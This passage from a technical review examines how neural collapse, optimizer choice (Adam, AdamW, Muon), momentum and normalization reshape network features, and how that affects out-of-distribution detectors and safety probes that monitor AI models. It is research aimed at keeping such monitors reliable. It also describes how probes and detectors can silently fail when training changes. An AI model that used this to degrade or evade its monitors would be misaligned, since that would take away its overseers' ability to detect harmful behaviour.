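| One-layer projector | 0.38 | 87.4% |
| Full method | 0.39 | 65.1% |
| Squared-error loss | 0.47 | 71.8% |
| Trainable projector | 0.50 | 74.0% |
| No length normalization | 0.58 | 68.9% |
| Ordinary network, no projector | 0.77 | 94.9% |

The run with the most collapse was not the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The one-layer projector had almost the same NC1 as the full method, but its FPR95 was 22 percentage points higher. Across the seven runs with a projector, the correlation between NC1 and FPR95 is only 0.02. Adding the ordinary network raises it to 0.60, so the higher correlation depends on a single run. With ViT-Tiny, the full method gave a higher NC1 than ordinary training (2.75 against 2.47) but a lower FPR95 (83.2% against 90.2%).

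Eight runs are too few to rule out a benefit from collapse, and each change may have affected detection in other ways. But NC1 would have been a poor basis for choosing which of these versions to deploy.

The transfer results may matter for safety probes, because a probe for harmful intent is also a classifier fitted to frozen features, usually for a label not used in the network's training. If collapse harms these probes as it harmed the probes for new image classes, a heavily collapsed layer would be good for an OOD score but bad for a safety probe, and a developer would have to attach the two monitors to different layers. This is an inference from image classifiers, since Harun and colleagues did not test safety labels or language models.

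### A compactness penalty

By contrast, Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, found that tightening clusters made detection slightly worse. Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls each feature vector towards the centre of its class. The penalty raised the ratio of between-class to within-class distance from 2.5 to 7.5, but lowered average AUROC over three kinds of unfamiliar image from 0.9483 to 0.9366.

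Both figures come from one random seed. Ray repeated the CenterLoss version with five seeds and found averages between 0.9209 and 0.9448, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. Ray did not repeat the version without the penalty. If that version varies as much, single runs of two equally good methods would differ by at least as much as these two figures about a third of the time.

The detector uses a small network to combine a Mahalanobis distance with a cosine similarity and the uncertainty of the classifier's prediction. Ray trained this network on 5,000 real photos of house numbers and 2,000 images of random noise as examples of unfamiliar inputs. Two of the three test sets contained different images of these same two kinds, so AUROC on them probably overstates how well the detector would handle a new kind of input.

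But this doesn't explain the gap between the two versions, because both used the same examples. The gap was also about as large (0.8955 with the penalty and 0.9079 without) on the third test set, CIFAR-100 images, none of which Ray used to train the detector.

It is unclear how much training the detector on house numbers helped, because the results in the paper's text and table differ. According to the text, AUROC on house numbers fell from 0.9163 to 0.8914 when Ray removed them from the training. The table shows a slight rise to 0.9222, and 0.8914 is the figure for CIFAR-100.

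Ray suggests that overly tight clusters leave less room between classes and make the covariance harder to invert, but tests neither explanation. The first is hard to reconcile with the ratio of 7.5, which means the clusters were further apart relative to their width. The experiment is weak evidence that compactness harms detection, and somewhat better evidence that much tighter clusters can fail to improve it visibly.

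### Directions that training discards

A stronger argument against collapse concerns the directions in which the features of familiar inputs no longer vary. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers trained on a single visual domain, such as satellite images or tissue slides. The classes in such a dataset share a sensor and style. Because these properties don't help distinguish the classes, little in training favors preserving them in the features. An image from a completely different domain may then differ from the training data mainly in ways that the features no longer represent.

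Yang and colleagues measured the effective rank of the features, which is the number of dimensions they effectively fill. It equals $k$ if the features vary equally along $k$ directions and not at all along the others. In a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes on six of eight datasets. The other two datasets contain photos of rocks and of garbage. Images within a class vary more in these datasets, and the effective rank was about 62 and 13 times the number of classes, respectively.

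Neural collapse could make a detector miss unfamiliar inputs if it leaves only a small component of each feature vector outside the subspace that separates the classes. Suppose the squared length of this component averages at most $\tau^2$ for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. Ignoring it then changes the squared distance between two inputs by at most $4\tau^2$ on average. If $\tau$ is small, a nearest-neighbour detector depends almost entirely on the class subspace, and it misses any unfamiliar input that lies near familiar ones there. The energy score has the same problem, because under NC3 the weight vectors lie in the class subspace, so the component outside it barely affects the logits.

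Mahalanobis distance should do better because it gives more weight to directions with little spread, but developers often add a constant to the variances to make the covariance matrix invertible, which limits this effect. Suppose familiar features have a standard deviation of 0.001 along some direction, and an unfamiliar input differs from their mean by 0.01. Its distance along that direction should be 10 standard deviations, but adding 0.0001 to the variance reduces it to about 1.

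As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained the classifier to reproduce the part of DINOv2's features that does not separate the classes. DINOv2 is a vision model trained on images from many domains. For images from other domains, average FPR95 fell by 11.6 points with Mahalanobis distance and 12.9 points with nearest-neighbour distance, and the effective rank rose in 39 of 40 tests. The gain may come from DINOv2's knowledge of other domains, which the classifier never had, rather than from the extra dimensions themselves.

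DINOv2's own features had an FPR95 of 1.1% on images from other domains but 81.2% on unseen classes from the same domain. Collapse could help detect unseen classes, because that seems to require the class structure that training sharpens, but it could make other domains harder to detect, because that requires variation that the same training removes.

Peng and colleagues also blame collapse for missed unfamiliar inputs, but they argue that the discarded directions still contain a usable signal. Suppose familiar images typically lie 0.5 from their nearest neighbours, almost entirely within the main directions, and have a standard deviation of 0.01 in the discarded ones. An unfamiliar image that departs by 0.1 in the discarded directions is 10 standard deviations out, but if it also lies 0.5 away in the main directions, its total distance is only $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.1^2}$, or about 0.51. Their detector,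 D-KNN, measures nearest-neighbour distance separately in the two sets of directions, standardises each score and then combines them.

They tested it on a network trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives FPR95 for two kinds of unfamiliar image, all on the same network.

| Detector | Handwritten digits | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.01% | 87.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 100% | 44.3% |
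| D-KNN | 2.3% | 32.0% |

D-KNN nearly eliminated the misses on handwritten digits, though the energy score already did so without treating the discarded directions specially. On ImageNet, the average improvement over nearest-neighbour distance was much smaller, from 57.1% to 54.6%. Peng and colleagues did not compare networks with different degrees of collapse, so their diagnosis is an interpretation of the results that they did not test.

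Measurements by Yang and colleagues support the idea that some signal survives. On the six datasets with low effective rank, unfamiliar images had larger remainders than familiar ones in 28 of 30 tests. Whether a detector can use this difference depends on how large the difference is and how the detector weights the directions of the remainders.

### Choosing a detector from collapse measurements

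In the CIFAR-100 results above, the energy score is the best of the four detectors on digits and the worst on house numbers. It may therefore be more useful to ask which detectors suit a collapsed network than whether collapse helps detection in general. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025, since revised) took this approach.

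The study compared 22 detectors on two kinds of network, a VGG-13 trained from scratch and a vision transformer (ViT) fine-tuned from pretrained weights. It used four image datasets for training, three training methods for VGG-13, and five random seeds. It sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the training images in the feature space of CLIP, a separate model of images and text. It compared the detectors by rank and, for each setting, identified those that were statistically indistinguishable from the best.

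The VGG-13 networks were strongly collapsed, and their class means were closely aligned with the classifier weights. The energy and maximum-logit scores did best on near inputs. On mid and far inputs, the best scores included CTM, which is the largest cosine between the features and any class's weight vector, and fDBD, which uses the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries. CTM suits these networks because a familiar input close to its class mean has a cosine close to 1 with that class's weight vector. An unfamiliar input scores lower unless its features point in nearly the same direction as one of the weight vectors.

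The ViTs showed less neural collapse. No family of detectors consistently performed best on unfamiliar inputs close to the training data, but reconstruction and residual scores did best on many of those at middle and far distances. These scores are computed by fitting a low-dimensional model to the features of familiar inputs and measuring how much of a new feature vector the model fails to reproduce.

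VGG-13 and the ViTs differed most in NC3, which measures how closely class means align with classifier weights. The overall cosine between them, derived from the reported NC3 values, is 0.94 to 0.98 for VGG-13 and 0.37 to 0.57 for the ViTs. NC1 differed by a factor of only about 1.5 on three of the four training datasets. The networks with "strong" and "weak" collapse therefore differ largely in alignment. They also differ in architecture and pretraining, either of which could affect the ranking of detectors.

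Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used a Mantel test to check the link within each group of networks. For every pair of model configurations, they calculated the difference in collapse measurements and the difference in detector rankings, then correlated the two. The correlations were 0.63, 0.62 and 0.37 for the three VGG-13 training methods and 0.70 for the ViTs. Random reshuffling rarely produced values this high ($p \le 0.002$). The correlations were still between 0.32 and 0.59 after controlling for accuracy on familiar images, so differences in that accuracy don't fully explain the link.

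They next tried to predict which detectors would work well on an unseen network. For each detector, they fitted a logistic regression that uses eight measures of NC1, NC2 and NC3 to estimate the probability that the detector belongs to the top group. They fitted these models on VGG-13 and applied them unchanged to ResNet-18. This method shortlisted about eight of the 22 detectors for each network without using any unfamiliar inputs for that network.

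They scored each shortlist by its regret, which is how much worse its best detector performs than the best of all 22 detectors. Their performance measure is based on the errors a detector lets through, averaged over all thresholds.

| Unfamiliar inputs | Predicted shortlist | Best fixed detector | Random shortlist of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 2.08 | 1.46 |
| Mid | 0.88 | 3.56 | 1.38 |
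| Far | 0.50 | 2.57 | 1.43 |

The shortlist cut regret by 55% to 80% compared with always using CTM, the best fixed detector, but this comparison favors the shortlist, which is scored by the best of its roughly eight detectors. A comparison with random shortlists of the same size is a fairer measure of what the collapse measurements contribute, and there the reduction was 36% for near and mid inputs and 65% for far ones. A developer would still have to choose one detector from the shortlist, and the regret figures assume a perfect choice.

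On 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned ViTs, shortlists of detectors predicted from collapse measurements were about as good as random ones. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that this way of choosing detectors transfers well only between closely related convolutional networks.

Their results could partly reconcile the conflicting findings. Harun and colleagues used the energy score, which was often among the best detectors on the collapsed VGG-13 networks. Ray relied heavily on a normalised Mahalanobis distance, which was rarely among the best on those networks. More collapse could therefore help one detector while doing little for another. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier first removed the directions with little spread, Mahalanobis distance improved in 50 of 64 comparisons on the convolutional networks. This fits the idea that detectors differ in how well they handle those directions,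 whether or not the directions contain a useful signal.

However, rankings cannot settle the whole dispute, because they would stay the same if collapse made every detector worse by the same amount. Yang and colleagues describe a mechanism that could harm many detectors at once. To determine whether collapse itself helps or harms, researchers would need to train one architecture to several degrees of collapse, keep everything else as constant as possible, and measure each detector's actual error. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier leave such a controlled test of their rankings to future work.

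## How the optimizer, weight decay and learning rate change feature geometry

Changing the optimizer is one way to vary neural collapse while keeping the architecture and training data fixed. Adam and AdamW differ only in how they apply weight decay, yet image classifiers trained with Adam often approach all the properties of neural collapse, while those trained with AdamW tend to show only some.

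### Where weight decay enters the update

Let $W$ be a matrix of weights, $G$ the gradient of the training loss, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. Plain SGD computes

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,(G + \lambda W) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,W - \eta\, G.$$

Coupled weight decay adds $\lambda W$ to the gradient, while decoupled weight decay shrinks the weights in a separate step. For plain SGD the two are identical.

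Adam keeps a running average $M$ of each weight's gradient and another, $V$, of its square. It then divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with large and small gradients take steps of similar size. Apart from a correction early in training, Adam with coupled decay computes

$$g = G+\lambda W,\quad M \leftarrow \beta_1 M + (1-\beta_1)g,\quad V \leftarrow \beta_2 V + (1-\beta_2)g^2,\quad W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\frac{M}{\sqrt V+\epsilon}.$$

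AdamW leaves the decay term out of $g$ and applies it at the end:

$$g = G,\quad M \text{ and } V \text{ as before},\quad W \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,W - \eta\,\frac{M}{\sqrt V+\epsilon}.$$

Adam adds the decay term to the gradient before dividing by the gradient's typical size, so the division also rescales the decay. Suppose a weight equals 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.0005, which makes the decay term 0.0005. If the weight's gradients typically have size 0.1, the division turns this term into about 0.005. If they have size 0.001, it becomes about 0.45, some 90 times larger. In AdamW it is 0.0005 in both cases. Gradients shrink once a network fits its training data, so coupled decay should have more effect late in training, which is when neural collapse develops.

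### The sum of the classifier's weight vectors

Zhao and colleagues introduced NC0 to study this difference. It measures whether the final layer's weight vectors sum to zero. If $W$ has one row $w_c$ for each of $K$ classes, the sum is $s = \sum_c w_c = W^\top \mathbf 1$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. Complete collapse requires $s = 0$ because the weight vectors must line up with the centred class means, which sum to zero. An NC0 that approaches zero is therefore necessary for complete collapse but not sufficient.

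The cross-entropy loss does not push this sum toward zero. For a training example with features $h$, the gradient with respect to $w_c$ is $(p_c-1)h$ for the correct class and $p_c h$ for every other class, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, the three gradients are $-0.3h$, $0.2h$ and $0.1h$, which add up to zero. The gradients always cancel in this way because the probabilities sum to 1.

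An SGD step on the loss therefore leaves $s$ unchanged, and only weight decay can shrink it. With decoupled decay, each step multiplies $s$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, so after $t$ steps

$$\frac1K\lVert s_t\rVert^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^{2t}\,\frac1K\lVert s_0\rVert^2.$$

Coupled decay also shrinks the sum exponentially. Without weight decay, the sum keeps its initial value throughout training. These results hold for any network with a linear final layer and cross-entropy loss.

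### Why AdamW can push the sum away from zero

Adam divides each gradient entry by its typical size. When $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\epsilon$ are all zero, only the sign of each entry is left, and the method is called sign descent. Zhao and colleagues analysed sign descent on a simplified problem with one training example per class. They fixed the features at a perfect simplex frame and trained only the final layer, a $K \times K$ matrix that starts at zero.

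In this problem, the gradient is always negative on the diagonal of $W$ and positive elsewhere, so its signs form the matrix $J - 2I$, where $J$ is all ones and $I$ is the identity. Each column of the gradient sums to zero because one large negative entry balances $K-1$ small positive ones. In the sign matrix, every entry has magnitude 1, so each column sums to $K-2$.

Since the signs never change, every step pushes the weights the same way. With decoupled decay, $W_t = w_t(J-2I)$, where the number $w_t$ follows

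$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta .$$

For a small enough learning rate, it settles at $-1/\lambda$, where the push and the decay cancel. Each column of $W$ then adds up to $-(K-2)/\lambda$, so

$$\frac1K\lVert W^\top\mathbf 1\rVert^2 \;\to\; \frac{(K-2)^2}{\lambda^2}.$$

For three classes and $\lambda = 0.1$, the weight vectors end at (10, −10, −10), (−10, 10, −10) and (−10, −10, 10). Their sum is (−10, −10, −10), which has a squared length of 300, and dividing by 3 gives 100. Increasing $\lambda$ to 1 makes every vector a tenth as long but leaves the angles between them unchanged, so stronger weight decay does not restore the missing symmetry.

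Coupled decay changes the outcome because it can flip the signs of the updates. An off-diagonal weight stops growing when its decay term balances its gradient. The diagonal gradients are $K-1$ times as large, so the diagonal weights stop at $K-1$ times the size. For three classes, this gives weight vectors proportional to (2, −1, −1) and its rearrangements, and these vectors add up to zero. Zhao and colleagues prove that the sum goes to zero under coupled decay if the learning rate shrinks to zero on a suitable schedule. Their summary table swaps the two sign-descent results, but their theorems and proofs match this account.

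The proofs do not cover AdamW's running averages or features that change during training, so whether real networks behave this way is an empirical question.

### The experiments

Zhao and colleagues planned 3,888 training runs of 200 epochs each. They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet9 and VGG9, on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The six optimizers were SGD, Adam and Signum, each with coupled and decoupled weight decay. Signum steps by the sign of a running average of gradients. For each combination of network, dataset and optimizer, they tried three learning rates, six momentum values and six strengths of weight decay. They analyzed only the runs that reached at least 99% training accuracy, about 2,500 in total.

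The table shows the final measures for ResNet9 on FashionMNIST in one standard setting. A W at the end of an optimizer's name means it uses decoupled weight decay. NC0 here is the length of $s$ divided by the number of features. NC3 is the distance between the weights and the centred class means after scaling each to length 1. This report adds the cosine between them, which is therefore $1 - \text{NC3}^2/2$.

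| Optimizer | NC0 | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.94 |
| SGDW | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Adam | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.96 |
| AdamW | 5.33 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Signum | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| SignumW | 3,186 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.40 | 0.02 |

NC0 started near 1.8. It fell by 81% with Adam but roughly tripled with AdamW.

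SGDW looks almost as far from collapse as AdamW, but in its case the weight decay was too weak to complete the collapse. With a learning rate of 0.0679 and weight decay of 0.0005, both values from the study's grid, the formula for $s$ predicts a fall of about 69% over 200 epochs, and the reported fall is 68.9%. With stronger decay, SGDW reached an NC3 of 0.10, the lowest among the best runs for SGD, SGDW, Adam and AdamW. But AdamW's NC0 and NC3 stayed well above Adam's even when Zhao and colleagues raised its weight decay by several orders of magnitude.

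Longer training did not close the gap either. After 2,000 epochs, NC1 and NC2 had improved in some AdamW runs, but NC0 and NC3 had barely changed. In a smaller test, a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet with AdamW also showed incomplete neural collapse.

The evidence for transformers is weaker. Zhao and colleagues trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and consider the results largely consistent with the others. But with both Adam and AdamW, NC0 rose and then fell as weight decay increased, while NC3 fell and then rose. The clear contrast between the two optimizers may therefore not extend to transformers, the architecture that most language models use.

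The amount of weight decay matters as well as its placement. When Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet9 on FashionMNIST using SGD without weight decay, NC1 was still about 0.2 and NC3 about 0.7 after 2,000 epochs. The best run with weight decay reached an NC1 of 0.02 and an NC3 of 0.13 in 200 epochs.

Another experiment moved gradually from AdamW to Adam. Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet9 on MNIST with a total weight decay of 0.0005, split in different proportions between decoupled decay (as in AdamW) and coupled decay (as in Adam). As the coupled share grew, NC0, NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly, while validation accuracy hardly changed. A developer who switched between the two optimizers and checked only accuracy would have missed the change in geometry. The experiment included no monitors, so it doesn't show whether the change would have affected one.

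### Partial collapse and the scores it affects

AdamW can also produce what Zhao and colleagues call partial neural collapse, as it did in the AdamW network mentioned earlier. NC1 and NC2 were very low, but NC3 was 0.49 and NC0 had grown to 8.09. The features had collapsed tightly and almost symmetrically, but the classifier's weights did not match them.

Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances don't use the final-layer weights. They depend on how the features cluster, which NC1 measures much more directly than NC0 or NC3 does. Distance scores could therefore work as well on an AdamW network that fails the test for complete collapse as on a fully collapsed network.

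Harun and colleagues found better detection at more collapsed layers, and their networks may be an example. Zhao and colleagues say that the study used AdamW and reported NC3 values of around 0.5, which they do not count as true neural collapse. The improvement in detection therefore did not require all the properties at once.

NC0 has a more direct effect on the maximum-logit and energy scores. Adding the same vector $v$ to every weight vector adds $v \cdot h$ to every logit. The predicted probabilities stay the same because they depend only on differences between logits, but both scores change by $v \cdot h$.

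In the three-class example, the average of the three weight vectors, which is the vector they share, is about (−3.3, −3.3, −3.3). Subtracting it from the first leaves about (13.3, −6.7, −6.7). After the same subtraction from all three, the vectors form a perfect simplex frame, so the shared vector is the only departure from collapse. The entries of familiar features add up to zero, so the shared vector does not affect their logits. But if an unfamiliar input has an extra component of (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), every logit falls by 1 and the input looks less familiar by the energy score. An extra component of (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1) raises every logit by 1 and makes the input look more familiar. Under full collapse, neither component would change the energy score. The sensitivity that the shared vector adds could help or harm detection.

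A vector shared by all the class weights can also raise NC3 without any mismatch in how the classifier separates classes. In the sign-descent solution with ten classes, the cosine between weights and class means is $2\sqrt{K-1}/K = 0.6$, which corresponds to an NC3 of 0.89. Subtracting the average weight vector would bring NC3 to zero. A shared vector may explain part of AdamW's high NC3 in real networks. Across 399 runs of ResNet9 on FashionMNIST, NC0 accounted for 73% of the variation in NC3. Recomputing NC3 after subtracting the average weight vector would show how much of the gap affects classification.

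### Momentum

Momentum makes an optimizer step along a running sum of past gradients instead of the latest one. In the version of SGD that Zhao and colleagues used,

$$V \leftarrow \beta V + G + \lambda W,\qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta V,$$

where $\beta$ is the momentum and $V$ is now the running sum. SGDW leaves $\lambda W$ out of this sum and applies it separately.

Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet9 on FashionMNIST with the same weight decay but with momentum of either 0.7 or 0.9. The two runs reached nearly the same training loss, but collapse was considerably stronger with 0.9. Networks that fit the training data equally well can therefore have different geometry, and momentum affects which solution training reaches as well as how quickly it gets there.

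However, the experiment does not separate the effect of momentum from that of step size. A steady gradient builds up in the running sum to $1/(1-\beta)$ times its size, which is about 3.3 times for a momentum of 0.7 and 10 times for 0.9. The run with momentum 0.9 therefore took steps roughly three times as large in directions where the gradient was steady. Coupled decay builds up by the same factor, so the sum of the weight vectors shrinks by about $\eta\lambda/(1-\beta)$ of its length per step. SGDW's decay does not build up, which probably explains much of the gap between SGD and SGDW in the table.

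Momentum seems to promote collapse only when combined with weight decay. In runs without decay, NC1, NC2 and NC3 were all fairly large, and they were somewhat smaller with less momentum.

### Learning rate

There is very little evidence on how the learning rate affects feature geometry. For SGD with decoupled decay, the formula for $s$ depends on $\eta$ and $\lambda$ only through their product, so doubling the learning rate shrinks the sum as fast as doubling the weight decay. A higher learning rate also changes how the network learns its features, but the formula describes only the sum.

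Zhao and colleagues tested each optimizer at three learning rates, mainly to check that their conclusions did not depend on one value. At each rate, NC0 accounted for 78% to 84% of the variation in NC3, so the relationship between the two measures was stable. This does not establish whether a higher learning rate produces more collapse. Their main plots average over learning rates, and they dropped runs that failed to fit the training data, which can happen when the rate is very high.

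No published experiment seems to vary only the learning rate and then measure a probe or an OOD detector, so the learning rate's effect on monitors is unknown.

### Features learned with Muon

Muon is a newer optimizer that several developers now use to train large language models, so a developer might well switch to it from AdamW between versions. It treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole. Any matrix can be written as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ hold perpendicular directions and $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each. Muon computes this for its running average of gradients, sets every non-zero strength to 1 and updates

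$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,UV^\top.$$

If the gradient is 100 times as strong in one direction as in another, SGD moves the weights 100 times as far in the first direction, while Muon moves them equally far in both.

In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Muon with AdamW and SGD by training a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer (ViT-S) on ImageNet, and two GPT-2 language models on web text. They kept the architecture, data and training budget the same across optimizers and used the learning rate that worked best for each. They then tested what amounts to a refitted probe on the vision networks, by fitting linear classifiers to the frozen penultimate-layer features for four new tasks (satellite images, flowers, food and cars).

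The table gives results for ViT-S. Effective rank is averaged over the network's 12 layers, and the other columns give the linear classifiers' accuracy, averaged over three seeds.

| Optimizer | Effective rank | Satellite | Flowers | Food | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.86 | 95.6% | 84.6% | 71.6% | 44.8% |
| SGD | 3.39 | 95.5% | 84.7% | 69.2% | 40.4% |
| Muon | 6.88 | 95.8% | 86.0% | 71.9% | 46.4% |

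Muon had the highest average accuracy on all four tasks, and again on all four with ResNet-18. Some margins were small compared with the variation between seeds, which reached 2 percentage points for AdamW on cars. Muon trains faster, so at an equal budget its networks may simply have been better trained.

Effective rank was a poor guide to how well the probes worked. It was nearly four times as high with Muon as with AdamW, but probe accuracy rose by less than 2 points on every task. SGD also had a higher effective rank than AdamW, but its probes did worse on three of the four tasks.

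Ruan and colleagues' measure of effective rank may exaggerate the differences. For ViT-S, they computed it from one average vector per class, which hides all variation within classes, and did not subtract the overall mean. A large component shared by every class would push the effective rank towards 1 even if the classes differed along many directions, and a probe could cancel that component with its offset. The gap was smaller in the language models. Effective rank was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with AdamW in the smaller GPT-2, and 29.7 and 28.3 in a single run of the larger one.

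Ruan and colleagues also analysed a simplified problem in which classes fall into groups, as dog breeds do. Each input has a component of strength $a$ that it shares with its group and a component of strength $b$ that is unique to its class. With $n$ classes per group, the ratio of between-group to within-group signal in the logits is

$$\rho_{\text{Muon}} = \sqrt{1+\frac{a^2n}{b^2}},\qquad \rho_{\text{Adam}} = 1+\frac{an}{b},$$

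where Adam stands for its sign-only version without weight decay. With equal strengths and eight classes per group, the ratio is 3 for Muon and 9 for Adam. Fine distinctions are therefore fainter relative to coarse ones under Adam. A probe that has to detect a fine distinction might benefit from Muon, but Ruan and colleagues did not test any safety probes.

### Adam and the axes of activation space

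Adam also treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 4), SGD steps in the opposite direction, whatever axes describe it. Sign descent steps along (−1, −1). If the axes are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), sign descent steps along (−1, 0), which is (−0.6, −0.8) in the old coordinates, so the choice of axes changes the direction of the step. Adam's step also depends on the axes, because Adam rescales each weight separately. Muon's update for a single matrix rotates with the gradient, as SGD's does.

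Nothing in the basic design of the residual stream favours its individual coordinates, yet some of them have unusually large values in trained transformers. In 2023, Anthropic researchers argued that Adam was the most likely cause. If so, changing the optimizer could change which directions dominate a distance score, even if the model's behaviour stayed much the same.

More recent work at Anthropic studied a different set of axes, the neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers. Each neuron computes one number and adds that multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. The neurons form a natural set of axes whatever the optimizer,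 because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. These findings are therefore not evidence for or against the 2023 explanation.

Individual neurons might also serve as monitors. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons as detectors of harmful text without training on labelled examples. These neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than trained classifiers. It would be useful to know whether such neurons are as easy to find in models trained with other optimizers.

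### Direct tests of detectors

*The Effect of Optimization Methods on the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Approaches* (2020) comes closest to directly testing how the optimizer affects detection. Abdelzad, Czarnecki and Salay trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with seven optimizers, using five random seeds for each, and applied seven detectors to every network.

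The table shows how often one detector failed to flag handwritten digits as unfamiliar when the familiar images were of clothes. The detector flags an input when the network's highest predicted class probability is low.

| Optimizer | Mean FPR95 | Standard deviation over seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 71.4% | 3.2 |
| Adadelta | 74.5% | 7.3 |
| RMSprop | 74.5% | 9.0 |
| SGD | 76.6% | 5.4 |
| Nadam | 80.1% | 6.6 |
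| Adamax | 82.1% | 9.1 |
| Adagrad | 87.0% | 5.2 |

The best and worst optimizers differ by almost 16 points, but results also vary a lot between seeds. An analysis of variance gives a p-value of about 0.05, which is borderline evidence that the optimizer matters for this detector. When digits are the familiar images and clothes the unfamiliar ones, the means range only from 7.2% to 11.4% and the p-value is about 0.35, so there is no evidence that the optimizer matters.

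Abdelzad and colleagues show a larger effect for a Mahalanobis detector applied to the logits. With random noise as the unfamiliar input, it did much better than the highest-probability detector on a network trained with SGD, but worse on one trained with Adamax. Changing the optimizer can therefore reverse a ranking of detectors. The choice of data could still matter more than the optimizer, even for the Mahalanobis detector. Its average FPR95 was 9.9% with clothes as the familiar images and digits as the unfamiliar ones, but 64.7% with the two swapped. The standard deviation across optimizers and seeds was about 3 points in the first case and 6 in the second.

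No optimizer was best for every detector and dataset. Abdelzad and colleagues looked for statistical patterns in the features that would explain the differences and found none. Neural collapse is an unlikely explanation because it occurs in the terminal phase of training, and they kept the version of each network with the lowest validation loss, which usually comes well before that phase.

The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the optimizer either, because each optimizer used its own default learning rate (0.001 for Adam, 0.01 for SGD and 0.1 for Adadelta). Abdelzad and colleagues left the effect of such settings to future work.

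Much more research measures whether a network stays accurate on shifted data than whether the shift can be detected. In *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022), Adam was more accurate than plain SGD on rotated digits (94.4% against 82.8%) but less accurate on PACS, a set of pictures in different visual styles (70.9% against 79.7%). Such results can't replace tests of detection, because a network that classifies rotated digits well may give them the same features as upright ones, which would make the rotation harder to detect.

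There seems to be no published experiment that changes only a language model's optimizer and then tests a frozen or refitted safety probe.

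## How normalization changes features and distance scores

Normalization's effect on monitors is better documented than the optimizer's effect, at least in image classifiers, where several studies changed the normalization and measured detection. Normalization can mean adding layers that rescale a network's activations, limiting the size of the weight matrices during training, or rescaling the features just before scoring them.

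| Method | What it rescales | Effect on features |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | each coordinate, by its mean and spread over a batch of inputs | sets the spread of each coordinate, but single vectors can still differ in length |
| Layer normalization | each vector, by the mean and spread of its own entries | fixes the length and slightly changes the direction |
| RMS normalization | each vector, by the root mean square of its entries | fixes the length and keeps the direction |
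| Spectral normalization | each weight matrix | limits how much a layer can stretch the distance between two inputs |
| L2 normalization | each feature vector, by its length | sets the length to 1 and keeps the direction |

The first three are layers inside the network. They usually also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, which can change lengths and directions again. Most transformers normalize only the copy of the residual stream that each block reads, so a probe on the stream itself receives activations of very different lengths.

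A batch normalization layer computes

$$\gamma_k\,\frac{h_k-m_k}{s_k}+b_k$$

for coordinate $k$, where $m_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation over the batch, and $\gamma_k$ and $b_k$ are learned. After training, the layer uses stored values of $m_k$ and $s_k$, so it only shifts and scales each coordinate. Refitting a Mahalanobis detector cancels such changes, but a frozen probe has no such protection. If fine-tuning raises a stored mean from 2 to 3, with $s_k$ and $\gamma_k$ both 1, that coordinate falls by 1 for every input and the probe's scores shift accordingly.

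### Batch normalization, weight decay and collapse

Pan and Cao (2023), in *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*, proved that batch normalization and weight decay can together push a classifier towards neural collapse. If a batch normalization layer without offsets comes just before the final linear layer, the mean squared length of the features is $\sum_k \gamma_k^2$, so weight decay on $\gamma$ keeps the features short.

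Short features matter because of how the loss behaves. Let the features have a root-mean-square length of at most $\alpha$, and the $K$ class weight vectors one of at most $\beta$. The lowest possible cross-entropy loss is then

$$\log\!\Big(1+(K-1)\,e^{-\frac{K}{K-1}\alpha\beta}\Big),$$

and only a collapsed network reaches it. For three classes, this minimum is 0.095 if $\alpha\beta = 2$ but 0.0000006 if $\alpha\beta = 10$. With long vectors, many arrangements have a loss close to zero, so a low loss reveals little about the geometry. With short vectors, a network has to come close to the collapsed arrangement to approach the minimum.

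Pan and Cao turn this into a guarantee. If the regularized loss is within $\epsilon$ of its minimum and the weight decay is $\lambda$, then in most classes the average cosine between two feature vectors is at least

$$1-O\!\left((K/\lambda)^{O(K)}\sqrt{\epsilon}\right).$$

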